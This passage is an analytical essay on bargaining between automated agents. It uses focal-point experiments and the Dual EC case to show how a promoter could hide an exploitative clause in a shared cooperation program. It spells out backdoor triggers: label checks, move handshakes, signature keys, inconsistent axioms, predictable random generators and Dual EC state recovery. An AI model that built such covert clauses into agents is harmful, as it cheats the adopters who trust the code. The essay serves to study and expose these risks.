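If Tarn's design leads to X and Osei's leads to Z, then *a* is 2, *b* is 5 and the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%.

The same formula gives the largest tilt an adopter will accept at a given *q*. An adopter that could get 5 elsewhere will accept as little as 2 if it puts *q* at 71%, 0.56 at 90%, and 0.26 at 95%, so the tilt has no fixed limit. Engineered salience works by raising *q*, and it can succeed without persuading Osei that the design is fair or even good.

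Osei's best protection in this calculation is an alternative to agreement. If it can get *d* without a deal, the threshold rises to (*b* − *d*) / (*a* + *b* − 2*d*). The threshold is 87.5% when *d* is 1.5, and once *d* exceeds 2, Osei should refuse X no matter how popular the design becomes.

All of this assumes that Tarn can raise *q* independently of the tilt. But Osei knows that its partners can read Halfload too, and may doubt that they will tolerate the tilt.

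### Salience against self-interest

According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, Schelling thought that rational players would accept a focal point that put them at a disadvantage, and most of his own respondents did. Later experiments, with larger samples and tighter controls, found people less willing to accept one.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), the economists Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player would choose either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building, and they would earn something only if their choices matched. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey that Crawford co-wrote, gives the results. When every match paid both players 100, 90% chose Sears Tower. When a match there paid one player 100 and the other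 101, with the reverse at the AT&T Building, Sears Tower was chosen by only 61% of those who would get 100 there and 58% of those who would get 101. When the payoffs were 100 and 110, about half chose it. These shares imply that two strangers would match 82% of the time with equal payoffs and 52% of the time with a difference of one point.

Those trials were unpaid, but paid versions had a similar result. They replaced the buildings with two letters, one of which stood out more. When the payoffs were 5 each, 76% of players chose that letter. With payoffs of 5 and 5.1, most players in both roles chose the option that favoured their partner, so they matched only about 38% of the time, less often than if they had tossed coins. With payoffs of 5 and 6, or 5 and 10, most chose the option that favoured themselves and matched a little under half the time. The researchers attribute this to people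 reasoning only a step or two ahead. Someone who expects their partner to go for the larger payoff will defer if the difference is tiny, but will gamble on the option that favours themselves if it is larger.

With payoffs of 5 and 6, the acceptance threshold was 6/11, or 55%, so players whom the noticeable letter put at a disadvantage should have chosen it if they thought their partner was at least that likely to choose it. Since 61% of the partners chose it, the disadvantaged players would have done better on average by choosing it too, but only 33% did. They apparently doubted that their partners would go along, which suggests that a visible conflict of interest can damage the belief a promoter is trying to build.

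Hiding who gains does not fully fix this. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) had two players each claim discs on a table. Both earned money only if they did not claim the same disc, and the obvious cue was for each to take the nearer one. Players who knew only their own payoffs found it hard to ignore them, and coordinated no better than players who knew both sets of payoffs. When nobody knew the exact payoffs, the cue helped more, but still less than when the players' interests openly coincided.

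Greater salience does help. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, had 210 participants choose slices of a pie that was white except for one red slice. Two players earned money only if they picked the same slice. In four of the games, the red slice favoured one player and a particular white slice favoured the other by the same amount, with payoffs ranging from 10.1 and 10 to 15 and 6. The researchers made the red slice more conspicuous by adding white ones:

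| | Two slices | Eleven slices |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing red, equal payoffs | 70% | 92% |
| Players choosing red, conflicting interests | 53–55% | 72–77% |
| Expected matches, equal payoffs | 58% | 85% |
| Expected matches, conflicting interests | 49–50% | 57–61% |

Making the cue more obvious therefore restored some of the coordination lost to the conflict, even with payoffs of 15 and 6. The effect was much less reliable when the options also differed in total value. In one game, the red slice paid 20 and 10 while its rival paid 10 and 11, which resembles a choice between a rule that maximises the total and one that keeps payoffs nearly equal. Red's share was 72% with two slices and 64% with eleven. In another game, red paid each player 10 and a white slice paid each 11. With eleven slices instead of two, red's share rose from 4% to 27%, and expected matches fell from 93% to 59%.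 A promoter who publicises an inferior design might thus fail to establish it and still disrupt coordination that would otherwise have succeeded.

Another 98 participants saw all four kinds of pie and chose red more often, even when there were only two slices. According to an earlier draft, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2021), their expected matches in the four conflict games were between 54% and 77%. The researchers think people learned to rely on the red slice where it was most obvious, then carried the habit over to the other pies. If designers do the same, Tarn would benefit from establishing Halfload first in disputes where very little depends on the rule.

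Osei's side can have focal points too. Isoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with three options paying (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9). The equal option was chosen by 69% of players. When the third option paid (9, 8) instead, it was just as unique, but only 5.6% chose it. An even split might therefore beat two tilted designs if neither side loses much by it. But it would also have to compete with better-known names. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered people $5 for matching on one of three names. When the names were two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest were divided between the presidents.

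Even a slightly worse option can attract people by being different when the alternatives all look alike. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008), in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*, used a grid with thirty ways to match, each paying both players 100. They lowered one payoff to 46, 87 or 99, and found that the inferior cell could attract players or guide them to closely related cells. No match favoured one player over the other, so the result bears more on poor designs than on designs that favour their author.

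### Recommendations that favour one side

Tarn would recommend Halfload outright, unlike a cue such as a red slice, which doesn't tell anyone what to do. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) studied explicit recommendations in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*. Their 288 participants in Istanbul played games in which two people earned money only by choosing different actions, and one action paid more than the other. A computer recommended the better-paid action to one player, picked at random, and the worse-paid action to the other.

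The unfavoured player is in Osei's position. Obeying earns the smaller payoff if the partner also obeys, and disobeying earns the larger payoff if the partner does not. The acceptance threshold is therefore the larger payoff divided by the sum of the two, and it is possible to set it beside what people did:

| Payoffs | Acceptance threshold | Favoured players who obeyed | Unfavoured players who obeyed |
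|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 92% | 84% |
| 13 and 7 | 65% | 87% | 79% |
| 10 and 4 | 71% | 94% | 67% |
| 7 and 1 | 88% | 91% | 58% |
| 10 and 1 | 91% | 87% | 47% |
| 13 and 1 | 93% | 92% | 41% |

Obedience among unfavoured players falls steadily as the threshold rises. In the last two games, unfavoured players lost nothing on average by refusing, because the favoured players obeyed slightly too rarely to make obeying worthwhile.

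Anbarcı and colleagues instead suggest that people will give up money to avoid a very unequal result. Their model predicts the same ordering, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. Another part of the experiment gives theirs some support. When the researchers let one player in each pair decide whether to hear a recommendation, those players asked for one 78% of the time. In the 10 and 1 game, 98% of favoured players then followed the recommendation, well above the threshold. Only half of the unfavoured players did, so some people evidently refuse a bad deal even when accepting it would earn them more.

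The recommendations still improved coordination. The shares imply that with payoffs of 10 and 7, pairs coordinated about 79% of the time with a recommendation and 48% without one. With payoffs of 13 and 1, the figures were 42% and 30%.

That computer favoured each player equally often, while Halfload would favour Tarn every time. *Fairness versus efficiency* reports an experiment closer to Halfload, using a game in which both players benefit if at least one volunteers to bear a cost. The experimenters varied how often each player received the recommendation to volunteer. Recommendations improved the overall result even when they burdened one player more than the other. This is encouraging for a promoter, but the recommendations came from an outside adviser with nothing to gain, who is easier to trust than Tarn. People often react differently to an unequal outcome when they know who chose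 it. An experiment in which the recommender also plays, and profits when the others comply, would test the threat much better.

The whole body of evidence has a similar gap. The participants mostly played for small sums, choosing between labels, and could not talk to each other. A company can consult its partners before installing a bargaining program and can change its mind later. But it may have thousands of partners, some of them strangers. The experiments support the claim that salience can sustain a moderate tilt. They give much less support to the extreme tilts that the formula allows when *q* is close to 1, since participants rarely had reason to be that sure of each other.

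### Lowering the cost of disagreement

Osei may also refuse on principle, as in the fairness disagreements that Stastny and colleagues describe. An agent built to protect the worse-off side would reject X whether Tarn chose the total-gain rule sincerely or for profit. The chance of such a refusal makes a self-serving term riskier for Tarn, who loses 10 if the deal fails, while Osei loses only 2. But Tarn also has an excuse, because a self-serving term and one that reflects an honest difference over fairness can have exactly the same text.

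A tilt is backed by the threat that refusing it leaves Osei with nothing. The renegotiating programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose would reduce the loss from refusing. They rely on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the players' programs that never leave anyone worse off than the original programs would have, and sometimes leave someone better off.

Each company keeps its ordinary program as a default and wraps it in a second program. The wrapper checks whether the other side has a wrapper too and works out what the two defaults would do. If the defaults would clash, each wrapper announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides as the clash. If the sets overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. If they don't overlap, the defaults run and the deal fails.

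Tarn might worry that announcing a willingness to accept less would weaken its position. Each set can therefore depend on the other side's program, so that Tarn's wrapper accepts a modest outcome only from a partner that would not have agreed to a better one. Each wrapper also adds outcomes that raise the other side only as far as its floor, which is the lowest payoff that side gets in any efficient outcome. The other side then gains nothing by becoming more stubborn. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for adding these outcomes.

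In the delivery example, the floors are 4.5 for Tarn, from plan Z, and 2 for Osei, from plan X. (The theorem requires a continuous range of outcomes, which the companies could get by drawing lots between plans.) If the designs clash, Osei now gets at least 2, which is all X would have given it. So *d* equals *a*, the threshold rises from 71% to 100%, and Osei has no reason to accept X as long as there is any chance of meeting a partner that uses its preferred design. Tarn is guaranteed only 4.5 instead of the 10 it hoped for. The protection is much weaker against a moderate tilt, such as a design that leads to Y, for which the threshold rises only from 56% to 60%.

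These wrappers themselves need some common design. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other exactly and recognise the wrapper's template. Both sides must also use the same selection rule, but the researchers show that neither has a stake in which rule it is, because each can adjust its announced set to get the same result. This is like agreeing on a programming language, and a promoter could harmlessly choose the rule.

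The list of possible outcomes is a more serious weakness. The theory takes this list as given, but in practice a shared format determines which plans the agents can propose. If Tarn adds a plan worth 11 to itself and 0.1 to Osei, that plan is efficient, because no other gives Tarn as much. Osei's floor drops from 2 to 0.1, and its threshold for accepting X falls from 100% back to 72%, almost exactly what it was without any protection.

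## How a hidden clause in a cooperation program would work

Osei can read a self-serving term and refuse it, so Tarn might prefer a clause that Osei never notices. The design might be FairBot, which cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot is provably unexploitable, meaning that Tarn's agents cannot defect against a genuine FairBot and have it cooperate. Critch and colleagues prove that this also holds for the version with a limited search.

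But the theorem applies only if Osei is actually running FairBot, its axioms and checker are sound, and the text it reads is the program that the opponent runs. A hidden clause therefore has to be in Osei's own copy or in something the copy relies on, such as its axioms, its compiler or a library. The theorem also rules out only one outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Osei can't use it to check whether a program divides €100 fairly.

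A very small change to the copy can be enough to make it exploitable. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which differs from FairBot in one reference. FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot's own text, while JustBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with a fixed file containing FairBot. If an opponent cooperates with that exact file and defects against everything else, JustBot finds its proof and cooperates, and the opponent defects and gets 4 points. Barasz and colleagues show that an opponent cannot exploit JustBot if the opponent decides only by what it can prove about other programs' behavior. Osei could test JustBot against FairBot, PrudentBot and the unconditional programs and get the same results as with the real FairBot. Barasz and colleagues remark that nobody should expect a JustBot to arise naturally, but somebody with a reason to write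 one could do so deliberately.

The clauses that follow are toy constructions. Only the handshake has a real tournament behind it.

### Labels

The simplest clause checks whether the opponent carries a particular label:

```
if the opponent's text begins with "TARN-7":
    cooperate
else:
    run FairBot
```

Tarn's agents begin with the label. They defect against any program that contains this check and run FairBot against the rest. Adopters still cooperate with one another, because it is easy to prove that neither adopter's program begins with the label, and the usual argument that two FairBots cooperate then applies.

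Anyone who reads the program can trigger the clause by adding six characters to their own program. Vik Timber could do this and take 4 points from Osei, and Tarn would have no advantage over any other cheat. Readers can see the exception in plain text, although Tarn might describe it as a compatibility check for an older version. Because everyone's code is open, such a label benefits its designer only while few people read the code closely, or while something outside the program, such as a trademark, keeps others from using the label.

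Some label checks are harmless. In *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant suggested cooperating with any program whose first 117 characters match one's own, whatever code comes after them. This is safe if those characters contain the whole check, run first, and cannot be overridden by later code, because any program that has them must then cooperate in return. A program can carry the label "TARN-7" without having to cooperate in return.

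### A handshake made of moves

When two agents meet repeatedly, the trigger can be a pattern in how the opponent plays:

```
if the opponent's first six moves are C, D, D, C, D, C:
    cooperate for the rest of the game
else:
    continue with tit-for-tat
```

Here C is cooperation, D is defection, and tit-for-tat means copying the opponent's previous move. An opponent that moves at random plays the pattern by chance once in 64 games. A longer pattern produces fewer accidental matches but takes more rounds.

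A team from the University of Southampton used such signals in a 2004 tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of political scientist Robert Axelrod's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contests. Programs could not read each other's code. Each played every other over many rounds, earning 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0. One league added *noise*, a small chance that a program would play the opposite of the move it chose.

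The tournament had 223 entries. Grossman (2004) reported in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* that 60 came from Southampton. But Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), who entered the Southampton programs, write in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that they submitted four teams of 28, or 112 programs, which was just over half the field.

Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves and compared its opponent's opening with the team's code words. Ordinary members that recognised a leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member got none. Members defected against outsiders, which lowered the scores of the leaders' rivals. The code words came from error-correction theory, so that programs could recognise each other even if noise changed a move.

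Southampton took the top three places. Slany and Kienreich report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the winner of the league without noise scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the 100,611 scored by the best program from outside the team. Rogers and colleagues put their winning margin at 13%, probably for the noisy league, which is their main subject. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that about 20 colluding programs would have been enough. The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005, and a Southampton leader won the noisy league again, by 5%.

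People disagreed about whether this was fair. Graham Kendall, one of the organisers, told Grossman that nothing in the rules prevented it. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered teams of their own, pointed out that the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly described agents that "recognise and collude with one another".

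Critics mostly objected to calling it a better strategy. CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog, argued that the average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat, so the method worked only because the prize went to the highest-scoring program. The economist John Quiggin made the same point in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004). Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* calls it more principled to pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn, but predicts that tournaments will usually reward rank.

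Noise changes the result, though the critics may have been right about the league without it. Rogers and colleagues simulated noisy tournaments with five team programs and 18 others. A team program won 96% of the tournaments, and the five averaged 2.35 points a round, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. Team members ignored stray defections from each other, whereas noise kept interrupting cooperation between the other programs.

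Another commenter at Crooked Timber asked what the sacrificed programs gained. In 2004, their sacrifice helped a teammate win. With a hidden clause, the sacrificed programs belong to Osei and Vik, who get nothing and have not agreed to it. Because Tarn doesn't bear their losses, the scheme is worthwhile for it even without a winner-take-all prize, and the objection that collusion wastes the team's own points does not apply.

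Anyone who learns the opening moves can trigger a handshake clause. Southampton guarded against impostors by giving leaders and members different code words, and by having members start defecting if a supposed fellow member did not keep cooperating. The leaders' code word was hard to learn because each pair of programs met only once. In a program game, a rival could read it in the adopter's source code.

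A reader may still mistake the rule for an innocent one, since many good strategies forgive an opponent after a particular run of moves. Slany and Kienreich found an apparent case of collusion in a 2005 league for individual entries. Two low-scoring programs kept cooperating while the winner defected against them, and they did the same for Slany and Kienreich's own entry, but not for tit-for-tat. Slany and Kienreich had no arrangement with anyone, and concluded that their program's ordinary attempts to repair cooperation had accidentally triggered the behavior. Deliberate collusion can be just as hard to recognise. Slany and Kienreich had also entered helper programs under an invented student's name, apparently without the organisers noticing.

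### A secret that only the promoter has

Tarn could keep the benefit for itself by using a *digital signature*, which the signer creates with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging one with that key is impractical.

```
if the opponent presents a signature of this meeting's number
    that is valid under public key K:
    cooperate
else:
    run FairBot
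```

A plain password would not work for long in a program game, because Tarn's agent would have to carry it in code that opponents can read, and the first opponent to read it could use it too. Tarn's agent can instead present a signature of the meeting number, which is useless in any other meeting. Tarn can produce the signature on its own server, so the private key never appears in an agent's code.

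Only Tarn can trigger this clause. A reader of the code sees a long constant and a routine that checks signatures. Both are common in honest software, and the manual might describe them as a way to authenticate service messages. Osei could run a million trial games without triggering the clause, because Osei can't produce a valid signature. Even a reader who recognised the clause could not use it. In the earlier version of Halfload, the trigger was a load number with a pattern that only Tarn's agents produce. If the pattern is that the number ends in 77, it is a label that anyone who spots it can copy. If Tarn computes the last digits with a secret key, the numbers can look random to everyone else.

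To check such digits, though, Osei's copy needs some information about them, so Tarn must choose a method that lets the copy recognise a number without letting Osei produce one. Signatures do this, but they are longer than an ordinary load number and they leave evidence. If Osei logs a valid signature next to a meeting in which its agent was exploited, Tarn will find it hard to blame anyone else. "TARN-7" would be weaker evidence because anybody could have added it to a program.

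### Flaws in the foundations

Tarn could also leave FairBot's code unchanged and alter the axioms. Oesterheld remarks that if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, the proof-based cooperators would always cooperate. Inconsistent axioms prove both a statement and its opposite, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from such a contradiction, including "the opponent cooperates with me".

Tarn could supply FairBot with extra axioms, described as shortcuts for the proof search, one of which contradicts the others. Hardly anyone expects to find a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic itself. Extra axioms would not look strange in such a program, because PrudentBot needs one to work, and Barasz and colleagues note that it could safely cooperate with more programs if its second test used even stronger axioms. A proof checker that mistakenly accepted an invalid step could do the same damage.

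The flaw's usefulness to Tarn depends on the length of the shortest contradiction. Suppose Osei's copy searches all proofs of up to *k* characters and the shortest contradiction takes *c*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that combining two proofs adds only a fixed number of characters, however long the proofs are. The contradiction therefore gives a proof of *c* + *e* characters that the opponent cooperates, where *e* covers the combining and the few lines needed to state the conclusion.

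If *c* + *e* is no more than *k*, the search succeeds against every opponent, even one that always defects, so Osei's copy cooperates unconditionally. Every defector gets 4 points from it, so Tarn gains no advantage over others. Osei would discover the problem the first time it tested the copy against a defector.

Tracing a defector's code gives a true proof, *r* characters long, that it defects. If the search also found a false proof that it cooperates, of at most *k* characters, the two would make a contradiction at most slightly longer than *k* + *r*. The search therefore can't find such a false proof if *c*, the length of the shortest contradiction, exceeds that. With *k* at 1,000, *r* at 500 and *c* at 50,000, Osei's copy is as safe against that defector as a sound FairBot, so the test reveals no difference between them.

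Tarn can use the long contradiction if the design accepts proofs from opponents. Accepting them is practical because checking a single proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, whereas searching through every possible proof would take far too long. Critch and colleagues point out that a search ends at once if the first proof it tries is the right one. A designer could save the same search time by having each agent submit a proof of its own cooperation.

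Suppose Osei's copy accepts submitted proofs of up to a million characters. Tarn's agent submits the 50,000-character contradiction, followed by a few lines concluding that Tarn's agent will cooperate. The copy confirms that each step follows from the axioms, so it cooperates, while Tarn's agent defects. An opponent that does not know the contradiction would have to find it before it could do the same. To someone reading the program, the axioms look plausible and accepting submitted proofs looks like a sensible way to save computing time.

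Anyone who has seen the contradiction can use it, unlike a signature that is valid for only one meeting. If Osei logs the proof, its rivals can reuse it with a different conclusion, and anyone can check that the axioms are inconsistent. Tarn would do better to save this clause for a few valuable deals than to use it on routine loads.

The ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent, so it has no axioms to corrupt, but it relies on random numbers. With ε at 0.1, these numbers determine the one meeting in ten in which it cooperates unconditionally. If Tarn supplies a random number generator whose output it can predict from the meeting number, Tarn's agents can defect in exactly those meetings and cooperate in the rest. In the rest, the simulation shows Tarn's agent cooperating, so Osei's copy cooperates too. Tarn gets 4 points in a tenth of the meetings and 3 in the others. The program's code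 is correct, so a reader would have to find the weakness in the generator.

### What a clause is worth

The payoffs from the first section show how much an adopter can lose to a hidden clause before they should abandon the design. Let *q* now be the share of meetings between Tarn's and Osei's agents in which the clause fires. When it fires, Tarn gets 4 and Osei gets 0; otherwise both get 3. Tarn therefore averages 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + *q*, and Osei averages 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 3*q*.

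| Share of meetings in which the clause fires | Tarn's average | Osei's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 66.7% | 3.67 | 1 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 |

Each time the clause fires, Tarn gains one point and Osei loses three, so a hidden clause is an inefficient way to take money in this game. If Osei knew about it, the two companies could do better by agreeing on an open payment.

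If Osei's only alternative is mutual defection, it gets 1 by leaving, so it should keep the design as long as 3 − 3*q* is at least 1, or *q* is at most 2/3. Mutual defection is a realistic fallback because two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium. This follows from a general result that Duclaux and colleagues state for equilibria of the underlying game.

Osei might put up with even more if it has other partners. Suppose half of its meetings are with Tarn, and dropping the design would mean mutual defection with everyone. Even if the clause fired in every meeting with Tarn, Osei would average 1.5 per meeting by keeping the design and 1 by dropping it.

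Oesterheld's compatibility result means that Osei could install an untampered FairBot and still get 3 from partners using any of the four compatible designs. If Tarn's agents also cooperate with a clean FairBot, Osei gains 3*q* per meeting with them by switching, so it should switch at any *q* above zero, provided that switching costs nothing. Tarn could try to prevent this by having its agents defect against every program without the clause. Osei would then get only 1 from Tarn's agents after switching, and the limit of 2/3 on *q* would again apply to their meetings. But the threat would also hurt Tarn, which would get 1 instead of 3 from each clean partner, and those partners could see the threat in its agents' code.

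### Stable only while adopters believe in it

With that threat in place, Tarn's program and the tampered design can form a true program equilibrium for any *q* up to 2/3. The clause has to limit how often it activates, for instance by working only for certain meeting numbers. Otherwise Tarn would earn most by using it every time, and Osei, left with 0, would do better by always defecting. At *q* = 1/2 the payoffs are 3.5 and 1.5, the unequal arrangement that two players can sustain openly under Tennenholtz's theorem. Tarn still needs to hide the clause because Osei has a better alternative.

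Without the threat, the two programs are not an equilibrium for any *q* above zero, because Osei would gain by replacing its own. Yet Osei may keep the tampered design for years because it believes that *q* is zero. It therefore expects 3 points whether it stays or switches, and has no reason to switch. The two programs are an equilibrium only relative to that belief. If somebody publishes the clause, Osei should switch immediately, even though the programs and payoffs have not changed.

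Critch and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for program games in general. They argue that it makes little sense to model designers as in equilibrium if they can't foresee the outcome of even one game between their programs. With a hidden clause, Tarn can foresee the outcome but Osei can't.

Osei might be able to correct its belief from its own results, depending on the design. A genuine FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so a single recorded case of this would prove that something was wrong with the code, the axioms or the text it had read. The ε-grounded version sometimes cooperates with defectors by chance, so one case would prove very little. Averages are even less informative. If a tenth of Osei's meetings are with Tarn and the clause fires in a tenth of those, Osei's overall average falls from 3 to 2.97, while Tarn averages 3.1 against every adopter it treats this way.

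## A documented case: the Dual EC random number generator

The nearest real precedent for a hidden clause is a random number generator called Dual EC (Dual Elliptic Curve). Computers use random numbers to make the secret keys that protect web traffic, so anyone who can predict the numbers can usually read the traffic. Dual EC was one of four generators in a 2006 standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. The design was public, but whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its future output.

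### The number behind the constants

Dual EC works with points on an *elliptic curve*, the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding two points gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding that many copies of it together. Shortcuts make this fast even for enormous numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the starting point and the result.

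The generator holds a secret whole number s, its *state*, and uses two fixed public points, P and Q. In the smallest version, s has up to 256 bits. Each round does two things:

```
output: the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits
new s:  the x-coordinate of sP
```

An observer who sees only the output cannot work out s or the next state, provided that nobody knows how P and Q are related. In a 2007 talk, two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that the curve has a prime number of points, so some whole number d always satisfies P = dQ. Someone who knows d can proceed as follows:

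1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. About half of them give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, and one of those points is sQ.
2. Multiply each candidate point by d. For the right one, the result is d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of the result, which is the generator's next state.
4. Run the generator forward from each candidate state and keep the one that matches the next few bits of real output.

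If d were 3 and s were 7, for example, the output would reveal 7Q. Tripling that gives 21Q, which is 7P because P is 3Q. Each x-coordinate belongs to two points that mirror each other, but both lead to the same next state. In Shumow and Ferguson's tests, 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state.

Calculating d from P and Q would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. But a designer can easily pick a random number, multiply P by it and publish the result as Q. A routine calculation then gives d. Shumow and Ferguson did this with their own Q because they did not know the d for the official one. Q works like the public key K in Tarn's signature clause, with d as the matching secret.

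P was the curve's usual starting point, so the doubt was about Q. The formulas are short, and a reader could check every line of a program implementing them without finding anything wrong. NIST (2013) acknowledged in a bulletin that the standard gave no origin for the default points.

### Into the standards

The NSA's role was hard to see from outside. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) found no document from the time that publicly named the agency as the source, and the 2006 standard listed two NIST employees as its authors. One of them, the cryptographer John Kelsey, later confirmed in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the points came from Dual EC's designers at the NSA. An internal draft shows how much he had relied on them. He wrote of his own passage on Dual EC's security, "I'm really blowing smoke here," and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys."

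Dual EC entered an international standard before NIST adopted it. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft on random numbers that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later used, and ISO included the generator in its 2005 standard.

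In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could also be generated another way, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d.

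NIST eventually compromised by adding an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points. But the appendix advised against doing so, and another rule denied certification to any product that did. Many products sold to the US government need that certification. Osei could change Halfload's preset without asking anyone, but a company that changed Q could lose customers who needed certified products, even if they didn't care about random numbers.

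The design also changed after publication. In the 2006 version, a program could mix fresh data into the state at each request, which often defeated the attack. A revision in March 2007 added one more update of the state at the end of each request, which made the attack work again. The official purpose was to protect the latest output if someone stole the current state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster way to do that without restoring the back door. Whatever the motive, reviews of the 2006 text did not cover the version that most products went on to use.

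### The default in RSA's library

Being in the standard did not by itself make anyone use Dual EC. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and NIST (2014) noted that most products containing it also contained other generators. The important exception was RSA Security's BSAFE, a toolkit that used Dual EC by default and that other companies built into their own products.

In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters, citing two sources familiar with the contract, that RSA received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. A longer version in the Lincoln Daily News adds that business leaders rather than technical staff handled the deal, and that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it. According to an official familiar with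 the proceedings, the NSA then used Dual EC's early adoption inside the government to argue for approval.

RSA categorically denied making a secret contract to include a generator that it knew to be flawed. In a statement that Princeton CITP quotes in full, the company said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in the industry, and pointed out that users could always select another. When doubts arose in 2007, it continued to rely on NIST's judgement. The statement does not mention the $10 million.

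Princeton CITP thinks RSA probably did not know about the flaw when it made the deal. Several former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company. But RSA's deference to NIST explains only why Dual EC stayed in the toolkit, not why RSA made it the default, since NIST never recommended any of the four generators as a default.

If these accounts are right, adoption and approval supported each other without anyone checking Q. The NSA cited existing use to get Dual EC into the standard, and RSA cited the standard as a reason to keep using it. Kelsey similarly says that NIST kept the original points because at least one vendor had already built them into a product. A promoter of a cooperation program could likewise cite early adopters as evidence of quality to people who assume somebody else has examined the design.

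### Years of public warnings

People noticed the problem before the standard existed, and many more heard of it soon afterwards:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Two cryptographers at the company Certicom, who took part in the standards work, apply for a patent that describes the back door and ways to avoid it |
| March and May 2006 | Academic cryptographers show that Dual EC's output is measurably biased |
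| June 2006 | NIST publishes the standard with Dual EC in it |
| July 2006 | The patent application becomes public |
| August 2007 | Shumow and Ferguson give their talk |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on leaked NSA memos, and NIST advises everyone to stop using Dual EC |
| April 2014 | NIST removes Dual EC from its draft guidance |
| June 2015 | The final revised standard omits it |

Dual EC discarded too few bits. This caused both the bias, which academics found without looking for a back door, and the weakness that made a back door practical. Shumow and Ferguson suggested discarding half of each x-coordinate, so that an attacker who knew d would have had to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities instead of 2¹⁶, which no computer could do. They also suggested a fresh random Q for each copy of the generator. NIST adopted neither suggestion. Kelsey recalls that when the possible trapdoor came up in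 a standards meeting, it "didn't seem like a real threat".

Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a back door, and wrote that they did not know whether the designer had d. After the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised their work, NIST told him it was keeping the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Critics could not meet this standard, because only someone who held d could have supplied the evidence, and that person would have had a strong reason to withhold it.

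Bernstein and colleagues write that public cryptographers considered Dual EC dead by the end of 2007. Yet it remained in dozens of commercial libraries for six more years, and many of the people relying on it had never chosen it and did not know it was there. Publishing an analysis of Halfload's hidden clause could fail in the same way if Osei's designer had installed a logistics package that happened to include Halfload.

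In its later review, NIST mostly blamed its own process. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists excessive reliance on the NSA's expertise, an editing committee that dismissed outside criticism, a committee member who championed Dual EC, and poor records. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside body that advises NIST, recommended in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that NIST employ more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be able to reject the NSA's advice.

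NIST promised to name all co-authors, identify the NSA's contributions and answer every public comment in public. Kelsey doubted that these procedures would be enough to stop another Dual EC. He put more weight on independent expertise and on recognizing that serious attackers target standards bodies.

### How the back door changed hands

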